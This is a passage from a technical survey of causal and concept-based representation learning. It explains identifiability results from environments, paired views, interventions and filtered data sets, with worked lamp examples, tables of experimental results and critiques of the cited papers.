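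Their measure of mixing is the mixed second derivative of each true factor with respect to two learned features. It is zero when every factor depends on only one feature, but also for the rotated factors, because z₁ = (r₁ + r₂)/√2 is linear in both features. A small value therefore does not rule out a rotation. The proof for unlimited data rules out rotations using the products of slopes, so a complete finite-sample guarantee would also need to bound those products.

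Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, gives an explicit formula. To reach an error of ε = 1 − MCC with probability 1 − δ, the number of examples n should grow in proportion to

(d + log(1/δ))/(ε²Δ)

where d is the number of factors and Δ is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the factors' distributions under any two values of u. Halving the error would then take four times as many examples.

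The formula can't hold in general. Δ is positive when only the means of Gaussian factors change, but no amount of data can exclude a rotation in that case. The proof also replaces a term of order √(d/n) with the smaller d/n without justification.

Jiang's experiments do not support the predicted gain from more data either. In the best of 15 training configurations, the error fell as n^(−0.0014) instead of n^(−0.5), which is practically constant. One experiment reached an error of 0.10 with 5,000 examples and ten factors, but another with the same Δ and the same numbers of examples and factors had errors of 0.53 to 0.65. Jiang blames imperfect optimisation, but even when training started near the true solution, the error fell only from 0.576 with 500 examples to 0.513 with 10,000, while the formula predicts about 0.13. There is still no dependable rule for how much data to collect for these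 methods.

### Matching two views of the same object

The second contrastive task needs pairs of related examples instead of environment records. A program can also create them from a single image by cropping, recolouring or rotating it, which researchers call data augmentation. The network encodes both views and has to pick out the true partner from a batch. A common loss for image i, called InfoNCE, is

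−log [exp(sim(ẑᵢ, ẑᵢ′)/t) / Σⱼ exp(sim(ẑᵢ, ẑⱼ′)/t)]

where ẑᵢ and ẑᵢ′ are the encodings of its two views, sim measures their similarity, and the temperature t controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between candidates. If the true partner has a similarity of 0.9, two other images have 0.2 and 0.1, and t = 0.5, the true partner gets 69% of the total and the loss is 0.37.

With a very large batch, minimising this loss amounts to making the two encodings of a pair equal while spreading the encodings of different images as evenly as possible. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, analyse this version of the objective:

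E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

Here x and x̃ are the two views, g is the encoder, whose output is confined to values between 0 and 1, and H is the entropy of that output. Suppose each pair shows one object under two lights, so its size stays the same but its brightness changes. If the output depended on brightness, the two encodings would differ and the first term would be positive. A constant output would make that term zero, but its entropy would be as low as possible. The best encoder therefore keeps all the information about size and none about brightness.

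Von Kügelgen and colleagues call the factors that stay the same "content" and those that may change "style". They prove that the encoder recovers the content up to an invertible function. The factors may depend on one another, and content may even cause style. But every style factor must have some chance of changing, and the designer must know the number of content factors. The encoder also recovers the content only as a single block. If an object's height and width are both the same in every pair, their sum and difference are too, so the pairs cannot separate height from width.

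In simulations with five content and five style factors, a flexible regression on the learned encoding predicted content with an R² of 0.98 or more. For style, R² was 0.07 when all factors were independent and 0.80 when content influenced style. In the second case content alone helps to predict style, so the higher value need not mean that the method failed.

The team then generated images of seven kinds of 3D object with known positions, colours and rotations. When small random crops were the only augmentation, the encoding predicted the background colour perfectly but identified the object only 14% of the time, which is chance for seven kinds. Adding random colour changes to the same crops raised object accuracy to 100%, so the crops had left enough of the object visible. The network had probably not encoded the object because the background colour was enough to match the views. In time-contrastive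 learning, too, a network can rely on one easy clue and leave out the rest. Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that it can be hard to design image changes that leave only chosen factors intact.

### Pairs in which few factors change

Pairs can separate individual factors if different pairs share different ones. Suppose objects vary in size, brightness and hue, and some pairs share only size and brightness while others share only size and hue. Size is the only factor shared in both groups. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, prove that it is enough to know how many factors change within a pair, without knowing which ones, if the factors are independent and each factor can be the only one that two random pairs both share.

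The rotated factors r₁ and r₂ show why it helps to consider how many factors change between two objects. If the objects differ by one unit in size and have the same brightness, r₁ and r₂ each differ by 0.71. A model that used r₁ and r₂ would need two changes to describe a pair in which only size changed, so the theorem excludes it.

In practice the number of changed factors may be unknown and vary between pairs, so Locatello and colleagues estimate it within a VAE. For each factor, they compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's distributions for the two images. They set a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest divergence and treat every factor below it as shared, replacing its two distributions with their average. With divergences of 4.0, 0.3 and 0.1, the threshold is 2.05 and the last two factors count as shared. The rule can miss small changes. With divergences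 of 4, 1 and 0, it would count the second factor as shared even though it changed.

The team trained 6,000 models on pairs from five image data sets and compared them with 9,000 models trained without pairs. The models trained on pairs consistently separated the factors better, especially when few factors changed at once. The reconstruction loss on the pairs was a usable guide to which training runs were good, so the researchers could choose among them without labels, which they had needed in the 12,000-model study. But they made the pairs themselves by drawing new values for some of the known factors. Pairs of frames from a real video may differ in nearly every factor, or always in the same few.

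Recording which factor changed can help further, but incomplete records hurt performance. On images of a robot arm, a method that used such records generally did better when exactly one factor changed. When several changed but the records listed only one, performance fell because the method forced the unlisted factors to stay the same.

*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) studies what annotated pairs can guarantee, including pairs matched on a given factor and pairs ranked by one. Such annotations also help to name the factors, because someone who records that two objects have the same size, or that one is larger, must already know which property is size. Unannotated pairs can let a model separate size from brightness, but they don't show which learned factor is size and which is brightness.

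In 2022, Johann Brehmer and colleagues extended learning from pairs to factors that influence one another. Their pairs show a system before and after a perfect intervention on one unknown factor. If every factor is sometimes the target, the pairs identify both the factors and their causal graph.

### Invariance as a common principle

These methods use different data, but many look for a property that stays the same. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) showed that 30 existing identifiability results follow from one theorem built on this idea. The invariant property may be a factor's value, as in two views of one object, or its distribution, as when brightness has the same distribution in two factories.

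The theorem requires the selected part of the encoder's output to have the same invariant property as the true factors and to keep all the information about those factors. An encoder that meets both requirements recovers the invariant factors as a block, up to an invertible function. The factors that vary are generally not identifiable, but they can be recovered if they are independent of the invariant ones and the encoder loses no information about the image.

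Much of the theorem's strength comes from its definition of invariance, which requires that mixing in any other factor would break the property. Someone still has to show that this holds for each kind of data. The user must also know which examples share the property, but doesn't need to know what the property is.

Yao and colleagues applied the principle to videos of ants to estimate how exposure to a chemical affected grooming. Each video was a separate experiment, and they penalised differences in a grooming classifier's error between experiments. When they had labels from only some of the videos, a suitable penalty reduced the average relative bias in the estimated effect from 100% to 20%. Too strong a penalty made the classifier less accurate. The result shows a practical benefit of invariance, but it does not test whether the classifier recovered the true factors.

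According to Yao and colleagues, many methods designed for interventions also need only a suitable invariance to recover the factors. To test this, they simulated changes that no real intervention could produce, cutting a factor off from its effects as well as its causes. They argue that causal assumptions become necessary later, when a researcher wants to learn the graph that connects the factors and to predict the effects of interventions not yet tried.

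## Learning factors from interventions

Most of the methods so far look for factors that are independent, at least within each environment. They fail when one factor causes another. Suppose larger lamps hold stronger bulbs, so that

z₁ = n₁ and z₂ = z₁ + n₂

where z₁ is size, z₂ is brightness, and the disturbances n₁ and n₂ are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Size and brightness now have a correlation of 0.71, so a model that insists on independent factors cannot return them. It could return n₁ and n₂ instead, which are size and the amount by which a lamp is brighter than its size predicts.

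*Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) instead treats factors as distinct if someone can intervene on each separately. For example, a sink and a mirror often appear in the same photograph, but a person can take down the mirror and leave the sink. Similarly, an engineer can change the equation for brightness without changing the equation for size.

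### Kinds of intervention and kinds of data

A perfect intervention on brightness removes size from the equation for brightness, for instance by fitting every lamp with a randomly chosen bulb. A do-intervention also fixes brightness at one value, for instance by fitting every lamp with the same bulb. An imperfect intervention, which many papers call "soft", changes the equation but leaves some influence of size, as in z₂ = 0.5z₁ + n₂. These examples all have one target, whereas a multi-factor intervention changes several equations at once.

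An intervention's targets are the factors it changes. An experimenter who turns a dimmer knows the target, but a biologist who adds a drug to cells may know which cells received it without knowing which internal factors it changed.

Data can also be paired or unpaired. Paired data show each object before and after an intervention, and *Concept Modulation Models* notes that both observations come from the same disturbances. Johann Brehmer and colleagues used such pairs. Unpaired data consist of separate collections, one without interventions and one for each intervention. Squires and colleagues consider this kind more realistic in fields like biology. All the results below use unpaired data.

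### The two-factor chain

For Gaussian factors, the inverse covariance matrix shows what an intervention did. The table gives the matrix's two rows for the lamps without an intervention, then with the variance of z₁ set to 4, and then with z₂ = n₂, so that brightness no longer depends on size.

| Data | Inverse covariance | Change | Rank of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | (2, −1), (−1, 1) | – | – |
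| Variance of z₁ set to 4 | (1.25, −1), (−1, 1) | (−0.75, 0), (0, 0) | 1 |
| z₂ cut off from z₁ | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (−1, 1), (1, 0) | 2 |

Squires and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Each factor's equation contributes one squared term to the Gaussian log-density, here z₁² for size and (z₂ − z₁)² for brightness. An intervention on one factor replaces only that factor's term. The rank of a matrix is its number of linearly independent rows. Size has no causes, so its old and new terms are both multiples of z₁² and the change has rank one. Intervening on brightness replaces (z₂ − z₁)² with z₂². These are squares of two different linear combinations of z₁ and z₂, so the change has rank two.

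A learner who sees one change of rank one and one of rank two can therefore conclude that the first intervention acted on a factor without causes and the second on a factor with a cause. If there are only two factors, the first must cause the second. If neither caused the other, both changes would have rank one. In larger graphs, the learner finds the factors without causes, sets them aside and repeats the argument on the rest.

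A linear mixing function preserves these ranks, so the learner can compute them from the data directly. With images, the learner can use the log ratio between the densities with and without the intervention, from which the mixing function's Jacobian cancels. The two log ratios are

3z₁²/8 − ln 2 and ½(z₂ − z₁)² − ½z₂²

The first ratio is the same as in the comparison of the two factories, even though the variance of brightness now rises from 2 to 5. Brightness cancels because its equation has not changed. The slope of the first ratio is zero for every lamp of average size, whereas the slope of the second is zero only for lamps of average size and average brightness. This difference remains under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates, so it is visible in the images too.

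The learner needs both interventions. If only the variance of size changed, a model with the factors z₁ and z₂ − z₁ and no arrow would fit all the data, because these two factors are independent with and without the intervention. Cutting brightness off from size excludes that model, because the two factors then have a covariance of −1, and a perfect intervention cannot create a dependence. Squires and colleagues prove that with linear mixing, one perfect intervention on each of the d factors is enough to recover the factors and the graph. In the worst case, fewer than d single-target interventions are not enough.

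### What one intervention per factor recovers

*Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) extends this result to images and other nonlinear data. The factors must follow linear equations with Gaussian disturbances, as the lamps do. The mixing function can be any smooth one-to-one function with a smooth inverse on the images. Each factor needs at least one intervention that targets it alone. The learner must know which collection is free of interventions, but doesn't need to know the targets, the number of factors or whether two interventions share a target.

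If all the interventions are perfect, two models that fit the data exactly must agree on the factors up to order and scale, and also on the graph, the targets and the mixing function. This requires d + 1 environments, compared with 2d + 1 for the identifiable VAE when means and variances both change. The factors may cause one another. The energy-based model of Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues also allows dependent factors, but it does not allow a change in the off-diagonal entry like the one in the table's last row.

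The proof compares two models, one with factors z and the other with factors h(z). Both must give the same log ratio for every image. If the second model's first factor, h₁, has no causes, that model's log ratio is a multiple of h₁² plus a constant (leaving aside shifts of the mean). The first model's log ratio is quadratic in z, so h₁² must be too. Since h₁ is continuous and takes every real value, it must then be linear in z. For example, √(z₁² + z₂²) has a quadratic square but is ruled out because it is never negative. Buchholz and colleagues repeat this step along the causal order to show that every factor is a linear function of the true ones, and then apply the results for linear mixing.

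Imperfect interventions recover less than perfect ones. Suppose an intervention only halves the influence of size on brightness, so that z₂ = 0.5z₁ + n₂. A rival model could replace brightness with the factor w = z₁ + z₂. Then w = 2z₁ + n₂ without the intervention and w = 1.5z₁ + n₂ with it, so the change still fits an imperfect intervention on one factor. A perfect intervention would rule out this model, because w would still depend on size afterwards.

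The graph also becomes uncertain. If brightness causes heat, with z₃ = z₂ + n₃, then z₃ = w − z₁ + n₃, so the rival model has an extra arrow from size to heat. Buchholz and colleagues show that imperfect interventions still determine the causal order, meaning which factors are direct or indirect causes of which others, but not the individual arrows or the factors themselves. Even the order is determined only if each intervention on a factor with causes changes how those causes influence it. If all interventions change only the disturbances, any graph without cycles fits the data.

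Several counterexamples show how far the assumptions can be relaxed. With d − 2 interventions, the learner cannot recover the factors even up to a linear mixture, and it is not known whether d − 1 would be enough for that. The distribution of the disturbances must also be restricted. If they are uniform between −1 and 1 and the interventions widen this range to between −3 and 3, a model with an arrow and a model without one can produce the same data.

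Do-interventions also fail to identify the factors under general nonlinear mixing. Setting size to 0 in one intervention and brightness to 0 in another gives the learner data from only two lines in the space of factors. A smooth deformation of the regions between the lines can leave all this data unchanged, so the learner cannot detect it.

### Reading the factors off a classifier

To learn the factors in practice, Buchholz and colleagues train a classifier for each intervention to tell its images from those without an intervention. All the classifiers share an encoder h, and the score for intervention i has the form that the log ratio must take:

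gᵢ(x) = αᵢ − βᵢhᵢ(x)² + γᵢhᵢ(x) + (wᵢ·h(x))²

For the intervention that stopped size from influencing brightness, the correct score has β = ½, γ = 0 and w = (−1, 1)/√2. The entry −1 shows that size had influenced brightness. One penalty on these weights discourages cycles in the graph, and another discourages unnecessary arrows.

The team tested the method on factors mixed by random neural networks and on rendered images of balls whose coordinates influenced one another. In the table, graph errors are missing or wrongly added arrows, and a reversed arrow counts as two errors.

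| Data | Factors | MCC, contrastive | MCC, ordinary VAE | Graph errors | Arrows in the true graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network, 100 measurements | 5 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Random network, 100 measurements | 10 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 1.6 | 18.6 |
| Images of 2 balls | 4 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 1.4 | 6 |
| Images of 5 balls | 10 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 2.0 | 18.6 |
| Images of 10 balls | 20 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 11.0 | 37.2 |

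The method recovered the factors well, even from images, where the theory did not hold exactly because the researchers had discarded pictures with a ball outside the frame. The results for graphs with four and five factors are weaker evidence than they seem, because those graphs contained every possible arrow and the method only had to find the causal order. With ten factors it also had to work out which arrows were absent, and it made few errors. But it needed a million images for ten balls, half of them from interventions, at 25,000 per intervention, and half without any intervention.

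All of these interventions also shifted the target's mean, which the algorithm needs but the theorem does not require. In a test with linear mixing, the interventions cut each target off from its causes and changed the variance of its disturbance, but did not shift its mean. The method reached an MCC of 0.05. On the same data, a version with a linear encoder reached 0.90, and the algorithm of Squires and colleagues reached 0.83. The data therefore contained the information needed to recover the factors, and Buchholz and colleagues attribute the failure to the shape of the loss, which makes its minimum hard to find. The algorithm often fails in cases like the two-factor chain, where the interventions do not shift the mean.

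### Other combinations of assumptions

Assuming a linear Gaussian model makes it possible to allow almost any mixing function. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) instead assumes nothing about the graph or the shape of the factors' distribution, but requires the mixing function to be a polynomial. If the learned decoder is a polynomial of the same degree, the learned factors must be linear functions of the true ones, plus a constant. For example, with one true factor z, one learned factor ẑ and degree two, neither ẑ nor ẑ² can contain a power of z higher than z². If ẑ contained z², then ẑ² would contain z⁴, so ẑ must be linear in z, plus a constant.

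A do-intervention then separates the target from the other factors. Ahuja and colleagues require one learned factor to be constant in the data from that intervention. If that learned factor depended on any of the other true factors, it would vary with them, so it must be the target itself, up to shift and scale. Do-interventions fail under general mixing because a general function can stay the same near two lines and change between them, which a polynomial cannot do. Their main result requires at least as many measurements as the polynomial has terms, which is 3,003 for ten factors and degree five. For mixing functions that are not polynomials, they need several do-interventions per factor, and recovery is only approximate.

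*Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions* (Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues, 2023) uses the score, the gradient of the log-density. In the two-factor chain, changing the variance of size changes the score by (3z₁/4, 0), which affects only the entry for size. Cutting brightness off from size changes the score by (z₁ − z₂, −z₁), which affects the entries for brightness and its cause, size. Encoders that mix the factors tend to spread these changes over more entries. The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) describes the method as searching for the encoder that makes the score differ as little as possible between environments. The method needs no formula for the factors' distribution, but the original version assumes linear mixing.

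*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) does not restrict the causal equations or the mixing function to a particular form. But it requires two different perfect interventions on each factor when there are more than two factors, and the learner must know which environments share a target. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) proves that for single-factor interventions, knowing which environments share a target is the same as knowing the targets, up to the order of the factors. Someone who cannot observe the factors will often lack that knowledge.

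| Work | Causal equations | Mixing function | Interventions | What they recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One perfect per factor | Factors up to order and scale; graph |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Any | Polynomial | One do-intervention per factor | Factors up to order, shift and scale |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Linear, Gaussian | Any smooth, invertible | One perfect per factor | Factors up to order and scale; graph |
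| Varıcı and colleagues | Sufficiently nonlinear | Linear | One imperfect per factor | Graph; factors up to mixing with some of their causes |
| Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues | Any | Any smooth, invertible | Two perfect per factor, with shared targets known | Factors up to order and a separate function of each; graph |

### Interventions on several factors at once

All the results in the table assume that each intervention targets a single factor. Squires and colleagues give the example of small molecules acting on cells, and concede that they would not expect every molecule to be so selective. *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (2024) drops this assumption for linear mixing, but it recovers only the causal order when the interventions are imperfect and the causal model is general.

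Ng and colleagues also allow nonlinear mixing. The interventions may be imperfect, act on several factors and have unknown targets, and the method doesn't require knowing which environments share a target. Each factor must equal a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise. The method first uses mixed second derivatives of the log-density. The derivative for a pair of factors is zero when the two are independent given all the others, so these derivatives show which factors are linked, but not the direction of the causal arrows.

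The method uses third derivatives of the log-density to find the causal direction between factors. Suppose z₂ = f(z₁) + n₂. The log-density then contains −½(z₂ − f(z₁))², whose second derivative with respect to z₂ is always −1. The third derivative is therefore zero, which marks z₂ as a factor without effects. The second derivative with respect to z₁, by contrast, varies if f is nonlinear. The method then removes the factor without effects and repeats the step. If f is linear, both second derivatives are constant, so the theorem does not cover the two-factor chain in its original form.

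Ng and colleagues recover the whole graph, but a factor can remain mixed with any of its causes that also directly cause all of its effects. If size causes brightness and brightness has no effects, this condition holds trivially, so brightness may remain mixed with size. If brightness also causes heat and size does not directly cause heat, brightness can be recovered on its own, but heat may remain mixed with brightness. For two factors linked by an arrow, the theorem requires eight environments that differ enough from one another, compared with three for Buchholz and colleagues.

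Intervening on several factors at once can also reduce the number of environments needed. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) show in *Beyond identifiability* that, with linear equations and linear mixing, this number can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of factors. For any two factors, each must be a target in some environment where the other is not. Four environments can meet this condition for six factors if each factor is a target in a different pair of environments. Ten environments can meet it for 252 factors if each is a target in a different set of five, whereas single-factor interventions would require 252 environments. The experimenter does not have to know the targets, so a varied enough set of interventions could meet the condition by chance.

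In this model, an intervention fixes its target factors at zero, so the data vary only in the directions of the other factors. To find the direction for size, Lee and colleagues take all the environments that do not intervene on size and look for the one direction in which the data vary in all of them. Every other factor is fixed at zero in at least one of these environments, so only the direction of size remains.

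This gives the factors but not the arrows between them in the graph. To find the arrows, the method compares two collections of data gathered without interventions. The variances of the disturbances differ between the two collections, by a different ratio for each factor. The disturbances can have almost any distribution, because the method uses only variances and covariances.

Lee and colleagues also bound the error with limited data, which few results in this area do. With p measurements and n examples, the error in the estimated mixing matrix shrinks roughly in proportion to

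√(r log(pn)/n)

where r is the largest number of factors that any environment leaves untouched. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many examples. The only earlier bound they know of, for single-factor interventions, shrinks with n^(−1/4), so halving that error would take sixteen times as many. The estimated graph is exactly right, with high probability, once its weakest arrow is strong enough for the sample size.

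This approach requires an unusually strict kind of intervention, one that fixes a factor at a single value. That is plausible for a gene that an experimenter has switched off, but a drug that only weakens a process would leave some variation. The model also has no measurement noise. Noise would add some variation in every direction, making the directions of the missing factors harder to detect.

### Adding concept interventions to an existing generator

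Interventions with unknown targets, like environment records, can separate the factors without naming them. Markham, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Intervening to learn and compose causally disentangled representations*, assume instead that someone has recorded which concept each environment changes. The pictures in one collection might be ordinary, those in a second might have unusual background colours, and those in a third might have unusual object colours. Each of these "contexts" then counts as an intervention on a named concept.

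Their method adds a context module between the latent input and the decoder of an existing generative model. The module has three layers:

z → ε → c → e → x

The first layer turns Gaussian noise z into a separate disturbance ε for each concept. The second combines the disturbances into concept values c. The third turns these values into the internal code e from which the original decoder generates the image x.

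The second layer implements the intervention. For the lamps, its ordinary weights would give c₁ = ε₁ and c₂ = ε₁ + ε₂. For training pictures from the brightness context, the layer removes the contribution of ε₁ to c₂ and replaces the weights on ε₂ with weights it learns for that context. The other weights are shared across contexts. A user can generate a picture with two altered concepts by making both replacements at once, even though the training data contained no such picture.

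Markham and colleagues deliberately avoid learning the causal graph, which they consider a much harder problem, but this makes some of the module's interventions inexact. Suppose size affects heat only through brightness. The ordinary weights then include a contribution of ε₁ to heat. A perfect intervention on brightness should remove that contribution, but the rule described above changes only the weights into brightness and out of its own disturbance. The module therefore reproduces an intervention exactly only when no other concept has an influence that passes through the target.

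The team used the sliced Wasserstein distance to measure how closely generated pictures matched real ones from the same context. This metric projects both sets onto many random directions and averages the distances between the projected distributions; 0 means they coincide. One test used simple drawings with a central object and four coloured quadrants, and another used rendered 3D scenes. The table shows average distances for pictures with one changed concept and for unseen combinations of two changed concepts.

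| Model | Drawings, one concept | Drawings, two concepts | 3D scenes, one concept | 3D scenes, two concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module, trained with the generator | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.014 | 0.051 |
| Module, fine-tuned with a pre-trained generator | 0.059 | 0.086 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| Module, added to a frozen generator | 0.086 | 0.132 | 0.048 | 0.063 |
| Original generator, contexts pooled | 0.166 | 0.248 | 0.049 | 0.056 |
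| Module, contexts pooled | 0.202 | 0.306 | 0.041 | 0.068 |

On the drawings, the module did much better than the original generator trained on the same pictures. This advantage disappeared when the researchers pooled the contexts, so the additional layers alone do not explain it. The comparison still favours the module, because the original generator has no input for specifying which concept to change. Three other disentanglement methods had distances of about 0.33 for single concepts, but they reconstructed the drawings far less accurately, so poor image quality may account for much of the gap between them and the module.

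The drawings in this test had independent concepts. On drawings whose concepts influenced one another, the module's distance for unseen pairs was 0.127, compared with 0.212 for the original generator on pooled data. The module therefore still helped, despite the imperfect treatment of indirect effects. Reconstruction became slightly worse on both sets of drawings.

The results for combinations in the 3D scenes are less convincing. Training the module with the generator gave a distance of 0.051, compared with 0.056 for the original generator on pooled data, and each figure comes from a single training run. The two faster versions start from a pre-trained generator, which cuts computing time by a factor of two to ten. Both scored 0.063, worse than the original generator, although Markham and colleagues write that the fine-tuned models consistently beat it.

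Markham and colleagues also prove that, if each concept is a noisy linear function of the internal code, interventions on every concept identify the concepts up to order, shift and scale. But the theorem requires the concepts to outnumber the independent directions in the code that they are built from, so concepts such as size and colour, each with its own direction, would not qualify. They acknowledge that their experiments violate the theorem's assumptions, so the evidence for the module comes from the generated pictures.

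## Recovering only the concepts that the data vary

Most methods that learn from interventions need at least one intervention for every latent factor. This is feasible for a lamp with two factors, but a photograph or a paragraph of text may depend on thousands. Experimenters also cannot control some factors, such as a person's psychological traits. In *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) instead ask what data a learner needs to recover a few chosen concepts, leaving most of the factors unidentified.

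### Concepts as directions

The mixing function f still turns d latent numbers, z, into an image x, and it can be any differentiable one-to-one function. But the numbers in z no longer have to be the true factors, or to mean anything on their own. A concept is a direction in the space of z, given by a vector a, and its value for an image is a·z. If d = 3 and size has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), an image with z = (1, 2, 5) has a size of 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. The z vectors of all images with the same size lie on one plane, and the planes for different sizes are parallel.

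A combined concept such as "large and bright" keeps its two directions separate and sets a value for each. Adding two directions to make a third can fail. *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (2024) reports that existing methods found correct representations of "white birds" and "small birds", but that their sum did not represent "small white birds".

To collect data about a concept, someone starts with a base collection and keeps the images that seem to have a chosen value b. People misjudge images, so Rajendran and colleagues add Gaussian noise with variance σ² to the perceived value. The filtered collection then has the distribution

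p_b(z) ∝ p(z) exp(−(a·z − b)²/(2σ²))

where p is the distribution of the base collection. With b = 2 and σ = 1, the filter keeps objects of size 1 only 61% as often as objects of size 2, and objects of size 0 only 14% as often.

Filtering data for a factor's value is different from intervening to set that value. In the chain where larger lamps hold stronger bulbs, filtering for lamps with a brightness of 2 gives an average size of 1, because bright lamps tend to be large. Setting every lamp's brightness to 2 with a dimmer would leave the average size at 0. Filtered data are often easier to obtain than interventional data, but we can't tell from them which factor causes which.

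### Why the number of latent dimensions does not matter

A classifier that tells filtered images from base images learns the log ratio of their densities, as in the contrastive methods. Here the ratio is

log p_b(x) − log p(x) = −(a·z − b)²/(2σ²) + constant

The Jacobian of the mixing function cancels in the ratio, as it did for the two factories. The base density also cancels, so the base collection can have any distribution. The ratio depends on z only through a·z, however many other directions the latent space has.

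The theorem covers n concepts whose directions are linearly independent. It requires at least n + 2 data sets, made up of the base collection and n + 1 filtered ones, and this minimum is typically enough. The learner then recovers each concept's value up to order, scale and shift. Five concepts in a 1,000-dimensional latent space would require seven data sets, while the interventional methods would require at least 1,000. The proof technique behind the identifiable VAE would also work, but it requires 2n + 1 data sets, or 11 for five concepts.

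The learner does not need to be given the concepts that each filter used. But it cannot recover anything about the other 995 directions, because no filter acted on them. The theorem also requires all the data sets to share the same mixing function.

Assuming that concepts are straight directions is a fairly weak restriction because the mixing function is so general. The assumption about filtering is more demanding, since a person who collects "large objects" will probably keep everything above some size rather than favour objects near one particular size. Rajendran and colleagues expect similar results for other kinds of noise, but their proof covers only Gaussian noise.

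### A worked case with two concepts

Suppose the concepts are size and brightness, and σ = 1. Someone filters the base collection three times: for objects of size 2, for objects of brightness 2, and for small, dim objects with a size and brightness of −1. The matrices M and B summarise these choices. For each data set and concept, the entry of M is 1/σ² if the data set is filtered on that concept and 0 otherwise. The matching entry of B is b/σ² or 0 in the same two cases.

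| Filtered data set | Row of M (size, brightness) | Row of B (size, brightness) |
|---|---|---|
| Size 2 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Brightness 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Size −1 and brightness −1 | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |

The theorem sets two conditions on the variety of the data. The first is that M has rank n, here 2, and that some list of weights v, one for each data set, gives vM = 0 while every entry of vB is non-zero. With v = (1, 1, −1),

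vM = (1 + 0 − 1, 0 + 1 − 1) = (0, 0)

vB = (2 + 0 + 1, 0 + 2 + 1) = (3, 3)

so the condition holds. The second condition is that for any two concepts, some data set is filtered on the first but not on the second, and another on the second but not on the first. The first two rows of the table meet it.

The log ratios for the first two data sets give the learner (t₁ − 2)² and (t₂ − 2)², where t₁ is size and t₂ is brightness. These squares measure how far size and brightness each are from 2, but not on which side they lie. Adding these two log ratios and subtracting the third cancels the squares and leaves 3t₁ + 3t₂ plus a constant. This sum increases with both concepts, so it supplies the missing information about sides.

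Suppose the third filter had used the same values as the first two and kept objects with a size and brightness of 2. Its row of B would be (2, 2), and vB would be (0, 0). Other weights would not help, because any v with vM = 0 is a multiple of (1, 1, −1). The third log ratio would be the sum of the first two plus a constant, so the third data set would add no information. Choosing the values independently and at random from a continuous range avoids this problem almost surely, provided that any n rows of M are linearly independent.

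The first condition also requires at least two data sets with different values for every concept. If each data set were filtered on a single concept, the learner would need two per concept, or 2n + 1 data sets for n concepts, including the base collection. Filtering on several concepts at once reduces this number but can require a lot of data. For five concepts, one suitable design has a filter for each concept and a sixth filter on all five. If the concepts are independent and each single filter keeps a tenth of the images, the sixth keeps only one image in 100,000.

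### Tests on simulated data, CLIP and LLaMA

To learn the concepts, Rajendran and colleagues adapt the contrastive method of Buchholz and colleagues, with one classifier for each filtered data set and a shared encoder h. The score for data set e is

g_e(x) = α_e − Σₖ β_eₖ hₖ(x)² + Σₖ γ_eₖ hₖ(x)

They tested this on simulated data whose base distribution was a mixture of Gaussians, with n + 1 filtered data sets. The table gives averages over five runs.

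| Concepts | Latent dimensions | Measurements | Mixing | R² | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | Linear | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | Nonlinear | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | Linear | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | Nonlinear | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 8 | 10 | Linear | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 8 | 10 | Nonlinear | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The encoder captured nearly all the information about the chosen concepts. But with three or four concepts, MCC was lower than R², which suggests that the learned values still partly mixed the concepts. These latent spaces also have far fewer dimensions than the 1,000 in the example that motivates the theorem.

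The team then looked for concept directions in CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. A caption works somewhat like a filter, since images captioned "a dog" share one concept and those captioned "a red flower" share two. They passed images of simple 3D scenes through two CLIP models with different architectures and used logistic regression to find a direction for each known property. On new images, the values along the shape direction clustered around separate levels for cubes, cylinders, balls and ellipsoids. The values from the two models were also approximately linear functions of each other, as the theorem predicts.

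This supports the idea that concepts can be directions in a trained model, but it is a weak test of the theorem. Logistic regression used the labels directly, and two directions fitted to the same labels should agree to some extent anyway. Rajendran and colleagues caution that their theory does not explain how CLIP behaves, because CLIP's training objective differs from theirs.

Their last experiment was an early attempt to make a language model more truthful. An existing method, Inference-Time Intervention, adds a fixed vector to some of the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes from a text. Rajendran and colleagues replaced the vector with a matrix so that the change could depend on the activations. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024), another version of their paper, gives the results for LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions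 that invite popular misconceptions, rose from 25.7% to 29.5%, but the model's loss on ordinary text also rose, from 2.16 to 2.61. In the usual natural-log units, this means the typical probability it gave the correct next token fell by about a third. The gain in truthfulness was small, and the intervention evidently affected much more than one concept.

### Learning directions from pairs of texts

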